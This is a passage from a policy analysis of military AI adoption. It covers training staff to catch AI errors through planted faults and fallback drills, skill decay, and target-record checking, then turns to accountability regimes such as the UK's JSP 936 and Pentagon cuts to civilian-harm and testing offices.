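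Real attacks can be just as rare. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war, there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic-missile attack that Patriot might have had to stop, according to figures in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Crews learned very little about either attacks or false alarms from an ordinary shift.

Instructors can insert errors into training cases so that trainees see enough of them. If an AI system makes one error in 200 cases, a trainee would need about 2,000 cases to see ten, which would take 333 hours at ten minutes each. An instructor can put ten errors into a single day's work. Removing the AI without warning is also useful, because a reliable system may not fail during anyone's course.

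A small experiment reported by Elin Bahner and colleagues in 2008 supports this. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial plant with help from an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the researchers warned that this might not be enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. A force therefore has to score what trainees decide as well as how much they check.

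Trainees should also learn where and why a tool fails. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them what errors it makes and why. It also found that aids that were right less than 75% of the time were worse than no aid. Maven's 60% score from 2024 would fall below that threshold, though it may be good enough for sorting pictures.

Course results will probably overstate how well people do at work, where there are fewer errors to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a particular object. People missed the object 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. Airports partly address this problem with X-ray software that adds fake weapons to the images of real bags during normal shifts, so that screeners keep seeing them. A headquarters could similarly plant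 false targets in a copy of its target list, as long as they could never reach the list that people use for strikes.

### A sample exercise with pass marks

In this illustrative exercise, a targeting team, including its commander, works through 60 cases in a day. The AI's output is correct in 48 of them. The other 12 contain planted errors: four out-of-date records, four wrong labels, two summaries with invented statements and two frozen displays. In the afternoon, the instructors switch off the AI for two hours without warning. They also send the commander twice as many targets as the team can check.

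| What instructors measure | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | At least 10 of 12, including any that would lead to a strike on a protected site |
| Correct outputs wrongly held | No more than 5 of 48 |
| Time to report a frozen display | 2 minutes |
| Time to finish the first case after the AI is switched off | 20 minutes |
| Share of wrong approvals without the AI | No higher than with it |
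| Commander's response to the overload | Cuts or delays the list before checks are skipped |

The limit on how many correct outputs a team may wrongly hold prevents it from passing by rejecting everything. But 12 errors are too few to measure a team's skill precisely. A team that catches 70% of errors on average would still have about a 25% chance of catching at least 10 of 12, and about a 6% chance of doing so twice with new cases. Instructors should therefore combine results from several exercises.

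The discussion after an exercise is as important as the score. Hawley and colleagues stress that someone who does the job well must explain to trainees why a decision was right or wrong. They observed that much of the training in Patriot units lacked this feedback, and compared such training to free play. An analyst who rejected a bad target because the picture looked odd passed by luck, and needs to learn that the real problem was the date.

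### Manual skills and how often to practise them

People lose skills that a machine has taken over. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic made its speed readings inconsistent and caused its autopilot to disconnect. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. CSET notes that the accident raised concerns about pilots losing skills because automation left them so few chances to use them, though a flurry of confusing alerts also contributed to the crash.

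Some skills last longer than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they often struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the automation and recognising instrument failures. By analogy, targeting staff might remember how to plot a position long after they get worse at judging whether a building is a barracks.

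In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on skill loss. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would then score below roughly 92% of the group's original scores. Skill faded more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

No single practice interval suits every job, but a unit can estimate its own. Suppose a group scores 90% after a course and 81% three months later without practice. If the score keeps falling by the same proportion, it will be 90 × 0.9^(*t*/3) after *t* months. With a pass mark of 85%,

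*t* = 3 × ln(85/90)/ln 0.9 ≈ 1.6 months

The unit should therefore practise about every seven weeks. It should test again after a few rounds, since repeated practice may slow the loss.

Users also need practice when software changes. Boeing added a new flight-control function to its 737 Max without telling pilots enough about it, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. CSET recommends that organisations consider requiring users to requalify. A minor update might require a short test on what has changed. A new language model would require more, because it may make different mistakes from those staff have learned to expect.

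New staff, by contrast, may never acquire the manual skill. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that software that filters information can hide the clues beginners learn from. They leave open whether people should first train on a less automated system. This seems sensible at least for targeting analysts, because someone who has never identified a vehicle without a yellow box around it can't independently check whether the box is right.

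### Five questions about a target record

An analyst can practise data literacy on a single record. In an invented example, the screen describes a building as "Vehicle depot, confirmed, last edited March 2026", and the analyst asks five questions.

| Question | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| What is the source? | One person's reading of a satellite image, which three later reports copied |
| What is the date? | The image is from 2019, and the 2026 edit only corrected a spelling |
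| What does the evidence cover? | Three pictures of the roof and yard, with nothing about who goes inside |
| Does any evidence conflict with it? | A 2022 note in another system mentions children at the gate |
| Who can correct the record? | An office at another headquarters, which usually takes two weeks |

Coverage is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose children use the building eight hours a day, five days a week, or about 24% of the time. If a picture shows them whenever they are there, three pictures taken at independent random times would still have a 44% chance (0.76³) of missing them. A report of "no civilians seen" would then be true but give the commander little evidence that civilians don't use the building. Pictures all taken on the same day of the week could be even less useful, since the children might have that day off.

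Trainees need to learn how to get their doubts about data acted on. An analyst noticed and recorded changes at the Minab school in 2019, but the official database wasn't updated. A course should therefore require trainees to submit a correction, find out who received it and check that the record has changed. Trainees also need to know who can put the target on hold in the meantime, since a strike may come before the record is corrected.

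### Current courses and specialist careers

The Pentagon's largest effort to teach AI accompanies GenAI.mil, a platform it launched in December 2025 with free training sessions. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said in July 2026 that "training is really the key" to adoption (MeriTalk, *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*). He wants instruction to cover how the technology works and how to use it in daily tasks. A task force also helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit AI into their work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

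Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. About 1.5 million people had used it by July. In September, more than 2 million used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These figures show that people have the tool and want to use it, but not how many received any training or whether those who did can spot an invented sentence in a summary.

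Drone courses are easier to compare, because Steckler gives their lengths.

| Training | Length | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| US Army Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course | 3 weeks | Six courses a year |
| US Marine Corps drone courses | 2 to 15 days | Six different courses |
| US Army operators of larger drones | At least a year, including basic training | Not given |
| Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones | About 3 months to become minimally effective | More than 50,000 pilots trained in 2025 |

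The Ukrainian figure is soldiers' estimate of how long it takes to become useful in battle, rather than strictly a course length. Still, it suggests that a graduate of the three-week American course will need much more practice. One analyst told Steckler that at least 80% of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. If that is roughly right, the number of graduates is a poor measure of what a unit can do.

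The Army could measure this cheaply. Since the course runs six times a year, some soldiers who want a place have to wait. If the Army assigned places by lottery, it could give recent graduates and those still waiting the same flying test, which would include jamming and a planted navigation fault. The difference in scores would show what the course had taught. A second test six months later would show how much the graduates had retained.

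In December 2025, the US Army created a career field for specialists in AI and machine learning (49B). Officers transfer into it from other branches, receive graduate-level instruction and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems. The Army said it might later admit warrant officers, who are technical experts. That could help with the problem Hawley found in Patriot units. Hawley and colleagues suggested that Patriot operators needed a professional path like the one in Army aviation, where warrant officers can fly throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff work and command. Steckler adds that the military needs technically skilled people in fighting units as well as in headquarters.

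British forces have an "insufficiently qualified workforce" for new technology, according to the Council on Geostrategy's *Technology's integration in the British Armed Forces*. The paper recommends AI literacy for everyone and more advanced courses for specialists. The diagnosis is plausible, but Capita, which provides training to the Royal Navy, supported the paper and could benefit from its recommendations. For NATO forces, JAPCC says people must approve a system's actions during training and early use, before moving to lighter supervision. This would let operators practise making decisions before they have to recognise a machine's bad ones.

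China's military has long used the slogan "five incapables" to criticise its own commanders for failings that include being unable to judge a situation or handle the unexpected. In May 2025 it announced a new university for the force that runs its information networks. The counter-AI training that Steckler describes also covers ways to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms. Other forces should therefore plant deliberate deceptions in their exercises as well as accidental errors, because a trainee who has seen only accidental errors may not suspect that someone has made two sources agree on purpose.

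### Testing people when they are tired

Most experiments on automation bias involve people who are rested and safe. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's leadership centre at Fort Leavenworth, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the Army must study it under stress. He wants researchers to run experiments at combat training centres, where large units fight a mock enemy in realistic conditions. The researchers would vary sleep, pace and the way the AI presents its advice, then measure how often soldiers follow bad recommendations.

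Hay bases part of the argument on NASA experiments with flight crews. Crews whose electronic checklists gave wrong automated cues followed those cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked to one another less before deciding. Hay suggests that a tired staff working at night might do the same, but this is a hypothesis to test, with no results yet.

The experiment would need more than one visit to a training centre. Suppose rested teams miss 10% of planted errors and tired teams miss 20%. Researchers would need about 200 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With 12 errors per exercise, each group would need about 17 exercises. The true number would be higher, because errors that one team misses often have a common cause. If several teams took part in each visit, the Army could collect this evidence over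 a year or two of exercises it already runs.

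## What leaders decide, pay for and answer for

Only senior leaders can order a year of such exercises, pay for the extra staff and accept that units will process fewer targets while they train. Almost every armed force says it is committed to using AI responsibly. Outsiders can test that commitment by looking for documented decisions that involve a sacrifice, such as extra spending or fewer targets processed.

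In risk acceptance, a named person judges that the benefit of using a system is worth the remaining danger. This judgment means little unless that person can also refuse and has money to reduce the danger.

| What a leader does | Evidence of it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the risk by name | A signed decision that states the software version, the use, the known weaknesses and an expiry date | Committee minutes that record no objections |
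| Sets conditions for use | Written limits, and a log of the times somebody restricted the system for exceeding them | An instruction to use AI responsibly |
| Funds fallbacks and practice | A budget line, days in the training calendar and scores from an exercise without AI | A fallback plan that nobody has tried |
| Protects people who halt a system | A rule that any operator may halt it, and fair appraisals afterwards for those who did | A statement that staff should speak up |
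| Has staff report incidents | Reports that include near misses, alongside the number of uses | A low number of reports |
| Corrects causes | Confirmation from outside the programme that the correction works | A manager's promise to act |

The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must cover training and technical checks. Practice also takes staff time. If a 20-person targeting cell worked without AI for one day every seven weeks, it would spend about 149 person-days a year on practice, or roughly 3% of its time.

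### The 84% figure

A popular statistic attributes 84% of AI failures to leaders, but the title of Vyborov (2025), *Why 84% of AI projects fail*, uses the same figure for the share of projects that fail. Vyborov tells executives that they, not the models, are the reason their projects fail, and cites 2024 research by RAND, an American research organisation.

RAND measured neither. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, it interviewed data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. The 84% appears to be the share of industry interviewees who named a leadership problem as the main reason, which would be 42 of 50. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of the interviewees were engineers who did not manage anyone, so they may have been quicker to blame their bosses, while executives might have blamed the engineers.

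The categories also overlap. RAND counts underestimating the cost of cleaning data as a leadership failure, but the project would fail because of bad data. The study is decent evidence that engineers often see their leaders as the problem, but it can't be used to work out what share of an armed force's failures better leadership would prevent.

### The American case for speed

RAND also advised leaders to commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, gave seven "pace-setting projects" only six months to produce a first demonstration with users (Department of War, 2026).

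The argument is that military AI is a race, and a force using old models gives away an advantage because commercial models improve so quickly. On this view, troops and developers learn fastest by trying tools in the field and correcting them within days, and rules written for older technology slow this down. Hegseth therefore told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Under Secretary Michael takes a similar view, saying that the department has historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

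The strategy gives each project a "single accountable leader" who reports progress every month. The measures Hegseth ordered are speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission. The public text sets no measure for wrong outputs, halts or recovery, so a project leader will find it easier to show progress by fielding a tool than by delaying it to correct a fault.

Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. An exercise that starts with AI and removes it halfway through would presumably count as meaningful use, but planners might avoid running one rather than risk a review.

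Fielding a tool a month earlier is worth the risk only if its accuracy is above the threshold for following a single recommendation. Suppose people follow 1,000 recommendations a month, 95% of them are right, and each right one brings a benefit *B*. If a mistake does as much harm as a right recommendation does good, the extra month brings a net gain of 900*B*. If a mistake does 50 times as much harm, the month brings a net loss of 1,550*B*. Hegseth's comparison is therefore sound for ordering spare parts but probably wrong for striking buildings, and nobody knows whether a tool is above the threshold until someone tests it. Early use can also speed up learning, which strengthens the case for it, but only if users find and record the errors.

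### Cuts to civilian protection

In 2022, after press reports of mistaken airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan of more than 100 actions to reduce civilian harm, according to Just Security. It created a specialist centre and put teams in the regional commands to work out where civilians were and how they lived. It hired about 166 people for this work.

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut the civilian protection programme's staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington or end the programme. None chose to end it, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest offered, and two rejected all three options. US Central Command asked to keep its full team of 16, warning of "an increased risk of target misidentification" without them.

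Hegseth went ahead, and officials said the aim was to let commanders concentrate on "lethality" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the Pentagon began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments (The Intercept, 2026). In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal legislation behind the programme (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). A year later the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department might be breaking federal law (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

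The government denies that it has abandoned civilians. In ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, a spokesperson says that the department considers civilian protection in every phase of planning and "remains committed" to its duties. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection". Maven can check records much faster than people, but somebody has to record where the civilians are, which was part of the job of the people who left. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon may now revive some of the programme.

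Law professor Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that such institutional choices explain preventable strikes, whether or not AI was involved. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Protecting civilians may therefore help a force fight, though better intelligence could have improved both figures.

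It is unclear whether the missing staff would have prevented the strike in Minab. If each of 1,000 targets needed half an hour, 16 people could have checked the whole list in about 31 hours each, while the one person left at Central Command would have needed more than 12 working weeks. So the old team had the capacity to check the targets, but nobody has shown that it would have received the list or spotted the school. Crootof is right that AI does not excuse the institution, but the cuts are a likely contributor to the strike rather than a proven cause.

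### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), assigns the duty of care to particular people. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that its AI projects have proper checks. The organisation's board must send an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can examine, to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant.

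A project's ethical risk determines who must approve it. The second permanent under-secretary, or occasionally ministers, approve critical and severe risks. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and the organisation itself handles moderate and minor ones. When developers hand a system over to the command that will use it, the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the command must withdraw it until people at the right level have reviewed it. After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones.

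Assessors base the rating on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so it can be too low when they don't. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users are expected to catch 70% of the mistakes. Uncaught mistakes should then make up 3% of its outputs. If tired users catch only 30% of the mistakes, the figure rises to 7%, and a project that should have gone to a committee may have received local approval. Assessors should therefore use measured catch rates.

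The rules are also vague about timing, requiring users to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the ministry has not yet turned this requirement into concrete contract terms. The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point" because many of the tools it depends on are unfinished.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the first public account of the results. It lists 17 organisations with a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), including the Army, Navy and Air Force. More than half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. Their most serious problem was a shortage of qualified people. The ministry describes the effort as at a "formative stage".

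The report shows that RAISO posts exist, but not whether a RAISO has ever stopped anything. It gives no figures for how many systems these officers oversee, how many incidents occurred or how often anyone withdrew a system, and it doesn't cover whether units can work without their AI. Some of this may be secret, but publishing the total number of systems reviewed and refused would give an enemy very little useful information.

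RAISOs answer for whether a sound process exists, but they do not test, certify or deploy systems. JSP 936 separately requires a statement of who is ultimately responsible for each use of a system. This person will often be a commander.

### Following or overriding a recommendation

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes what that responsibility can feel like. At 02:47 a partner nation's AI recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander has to ask whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. The strike goes well, but only because the procedure they improvised happened to be good.

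Published Australian doctrine does not yet explain how to handle such a recommendation, though the ordinary law of war applies. A commander must attack only military targets, take feasible precautions and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

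Commanders also answer for their subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, require commanders to prevent and act against violations they know of or have the information to foresee. These duties are hard to apply to software, because a program cannot commit a crime or face discipline. When an AI recommendation is wrong, the main legal question is usually whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on it.

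An officer who follows a recommendation has a strong defense if the system was within its operating limits and somebody made the checks that time allowed. The defense is much weaker if the officer knew the data was old. An officer who overrides the system faces the same test. Striking a place the system has marked as a school would need very good evidence. Refusing to strike rarely breaks the law of war, which permits attacks on military targets but generally doesn't require them. The officer may still have to explain the refusal to a superior.

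The Cove offers five draft procedures for units to try until doctrine catches up.

| Procedure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | Reading a score aloud does not make it accurate |
| Bias flag | Staff mark recommendations based on suspect data or a recently updated model | The flag changes the paperwork but does not stop the strike |
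| Second pair of eyes | Another officer must approve riskier strikes | Both officers may rely on the same record |
| Legal script | The legal officer asks five set questions | In 30 seconds, each gets six seconds |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, its score and the checks made | It covers strikes, so refusals leave no record |

They are well worth trying, particularly if staff prepare some of the answers in advance. Before the shift, a legal officer can establish whose rules of engagement apply and which model supplied the list. That leaves more of the 30 seconds for judging whether the target is lawful on evidence other than the AI's. The score of 0.94 also needs care because, even if it is well calibrated, it falls short of the 98% needed in the earlier example of a vehicle in open country.

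### Why following the machine is easier to defend

The Cove's article ends by reminding officers, "You can say no." Whether they do depends partly on what happens to them afterwards. An officer who followed a bad recommendation can cite the screen, the score and the procedure in their defence, while one who overrode a good recommendation can cite only their own judgment. If an override saves a busload of civilians, there may be no evidence that they were ever in danger.

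Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *f* the blame for following wrong advice and *o* the blame for overriding right advice. An officer who wants to avoid blame will follow the machine when (1 − *p*)*f* is less than *po*, or when

*p* > *f*/(*f* + *o*)

If overriding right advice brings four times as much blame as following wrong advice, this officer will follow any system that is right more than 20% of the time. To make the officer follow only a system that is right more than 98% of the time, the force would have to punish following wrong advice 49 times as severely as overriding right advice. No promotion board can adjust blame that finely. A fixed rule, such as no strike on a building without a recent image, is more realistic because an officer who refuses can point to it.

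This is a model of an incentive, and real cases are mixed. An Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot director who failed to stop an engagement in 2003, so going along with a machine does not always protect people from blame. Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza is disputed. The Cove recounts press reports that officers approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the figures in the reports baseless and said that Lavender is a database that supports human analysts.

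Leaders can reduce the incentive by reviewing a sample of both followed and overridden recommendations, including cases that turned out well. Reviewers should first see only what the officer knew at the time, because once they know that children died, almost any earlier doubt looks decisive.

### Reporting incidents and correcting causes

A force can review only the decisions it hears about. JSP 936 requires British defence organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe reporting problems with an AI system. *Laying the Groundwork* recommends that individual units have officers who report AI incidents, much as safety officers report mishaps.

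More reports can be a good sign, since people may be reporting a larger share of their mistakes. Suppose a unit makes 20 serious mistakes with AI in a year and reports 5. Its commander then stops punishing people who come forward, and the next year the unit makes 15 and reports 12. Instructors can estimate the share of mistakes that get reported by planting errors. If staff in another unit report 8 of 20 planted errors, the reporting rate is about 40%, so 12 real reports suggest about 30 real incidents. People may report more readily during an exercise, in which case the true number would be higher.

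The United States has lost some of its ability to keep such records. On the day the inspector general's report came out in May 2026, the commander of the war in Iran said that his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm that it could have used for this.

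Reports help only if someone then fixes the cause. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) calls a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to act, but "closed" only after inspectors have verified the correction. AI incidents need the same distinction, so that an incident is resolved when the supplier says it has updated the model, but closed only after a new test shows that the original failure has been fixed.

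### SUBSAFE

The US Navy has kept up this kind of discipline for more than 60 years. It created SUBSAFE, a programme to stop submarines from flooding, after the USS *Thresher* sank with everyone aboard in April 1963. Inspectors certify the design, materials, construction and testing of each submarine, and the Navy keeps the records for the vessel's whole life. A manager whose programme is late or over budget cannot waive a technical requirement on their own.

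| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1963 | 16 | One every three years |
| Since SUBSAFE began | 1, which was not certified | One in more than 60 years |

The earlier accidents killed 454 submariners, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The later loss was the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships, says the cause is unknown. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

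SUBSAFE probably does not explain all of the improvement. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that the totals depend on what counts as a loss, and many of the early boats were primitive. A fairer comparison starts after the Second World War. The Navy lost three submarines to accidents between 1945 and 1963, about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs must explain some of the difference, but the improvement is still large.

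AI software changes much faster than a submarine's hull. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a certificate for the old model is weak evidence about the new one. A certification programme can handle frequent change. The Navy revised the SUBSAFE criterion 37 times in its first 11 years, or about every three and a half months, according to testimony published by SpaceRef. It also runs a similar programme for the electronic controls that steer its newer submarines, which it started without a disaster prompting it. But a trained model is harder to inspect than a weld or ordinary control software, so certification would have to rely mainly on repeated tests.

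Those tests may take less work than it seems. At ten minutes each, the 3,000 failure-free cases needed to show an error rate below one in 1,000 would take 500 hours, which three analysts could finish in a month. Testing ten different tasks in the same time would need 30 analysts, and every failure would add to the work. A force could limit the work as SUBSAFE does, by covering only the most dangerous failures. It would certify functions that can lead to an attack, but not software that drafts memos.

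Sustaining the funding may be harder. SUBSAFE has survived decades in which nothing went wrong, while the civilian-protection programme lost most of its staff within about three years. A flooded submarine kills the Navy's own sailors, but the victims of an error in a target record are usually foreigners with no influence over the Pentagon's budget. The law does little to correct this, because an honest mistake is generally not a war crime and victims have no right to compensation for an accident. Crootof proposes a formal compensation scheme, which would also give the institution a financial reason to prevent further accidents.

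## Whether preparation keeps pace with deployment

The US Navy can count its certified submarines and how many it has lost. No armed force appears to publish similar counts for its AI systems, such as how many have a tested fallback. Six statistics would show fairly well how prepared a force is.

| Measure | What armed forces publish |
|---|---|
| Share of AI systems in use that have a written fallback | No figure |
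| Date a unit last practised the fallback | No figure |
| Time taken to switch to it | No figure |
| Work done and errors made without the AI | No figure |
| People trained | Ukraine gives the number of drone pilots it trains; the Pentagon gives the number of people who use its AI tools |
| Incidents reported and corrected | Scattered inquiries, with no total |

The first three figures mean little separately. Suppose 80% of a force's systems have a written fallback, units practised half of those fallbacks in the past year, and 60% of the practised ones worked quickly enough. Only 24% of the systems would then have a fallback that recently worked quickly enough, yet the force would look well prepared if it published only the 80% figure.

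A force can also add fallbacks every year and still fall behind. If 60 of its 100 AI systems have tested fallbacks, and a year later 90 of its 200 systems do, the number of systems with fallbacks has grown by 50%. But the number without them has risen from 40 to 110.

Test scores for the software cannot replace these figures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations. The Pentagon would also struggle to work out what share of its AI specialists it has trained. FEDweek reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) earlier found that the department had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying its AI workforce.

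### Users, commands and money

Deployment is much easier to measure than preparation. All US combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, use Maven for intelligence and operations data. The Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). If the Pentagon has shut down the older systems that Maven replaced, units can't return to them when Maven fails.

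The number of people using GenAI.mil rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, more than two in five of the department's roughly 3.5 million people, according to remarks by the Pentagon's technology chief reported in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The examples GAO examined include target recognition and AI agents. These totals overstate how many fallbacks a force needs for combat because they include tools, such as those that draft memos, whose loss would be only a nuisance.

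Spending is a weaker indicator because much of the money has only been requested. For 2027 the Trump administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. By comparison, the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) gives an estimate of $9.2 billion for global military spending on AI in 2023, though that estimate and the 2027 requests probably cover different things.

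Both requests belong to a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately from the ordinary defence budget. The House has told its armed services committee to plan for no more than $60 billion by that route, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. The officials in charge planned to give the services direction on robotics careers by 4 December, discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander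 by 7 January. None of the milestones Vincent describes concerns testing or practice without the machines. These could reasonably come later, since the memo is about setting up a headquarters.

The command might improve preparation as well as speed up deployment. Steckler says the Replicator Initiative, an earlier Pentagon effort to field drones quickly, gave units new systems without guidance on how to use them. A single headquarters could write that guidance and train units together.

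Creating the command requires new legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support for it in the annual defence bill looked weak. The officials wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers.

### Audits of the Pentagon's AI work

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division helps the rest of the department put its AI principles into practice. In February 2026 it had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

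A council where different parts of the department discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more cooperation could have eased difficulties they faced during the gap.

GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main answers. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

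The first answer is mildly reassuring, because a team that has identified a risk can act on it. The third is more worrying, because a system can drift outside its operating limits unnoticed. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and there were only 10 of them. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, three out of 10 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

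In February 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven. *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (Department of War OIG) lists the report's single recommendation as open. Both the report and the recommendation are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem is operational, such as a missing fallback, or administrative, such as a missing signature. In June, the inspector general announced a follow-up evaluation that covers the Maven report among others (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026).

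Another audit found weaknesses in how data reaches Advana, a Pentagon platform that collects records from 437 systems. MeriTalk reports that the Defense Department had not put several required controls on the connections between Advana and its sources. This suggests that the department has trouble looking after data even in ordinary administration, but it isn't evidence that targets are wrong, because Advana is not a targeting system.

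Together, the audits show a gap in oversight, because the department has not completed the tasks or reached the staffing levels it set for itself. They do not show that units lack fallbacks, since a brigade may have an excellent plan for operating without Maven that nobody in the Responsible AI Division has seen.

### The cut to the testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

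On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes the stated reason, that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best weapons quickly. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.6% of what the administration later requested for drone production.

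Critics usually say the order cut staff by about 74% and the budget by almost 80%. The staff figure depends on the starting point. The office had 94 people at the time, so reducing it to 46 is a cut of 51%. But it was authorised to have 126 civilians, and reducing that number to 30 is a cut of 76%.

#### What the office lost and regained

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

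The office has since regained some posts. GAO's staffing table adds up to 89 civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By then the cyber team was back to nine of its 10 posts, but the land-warfare team was still at five of 19.

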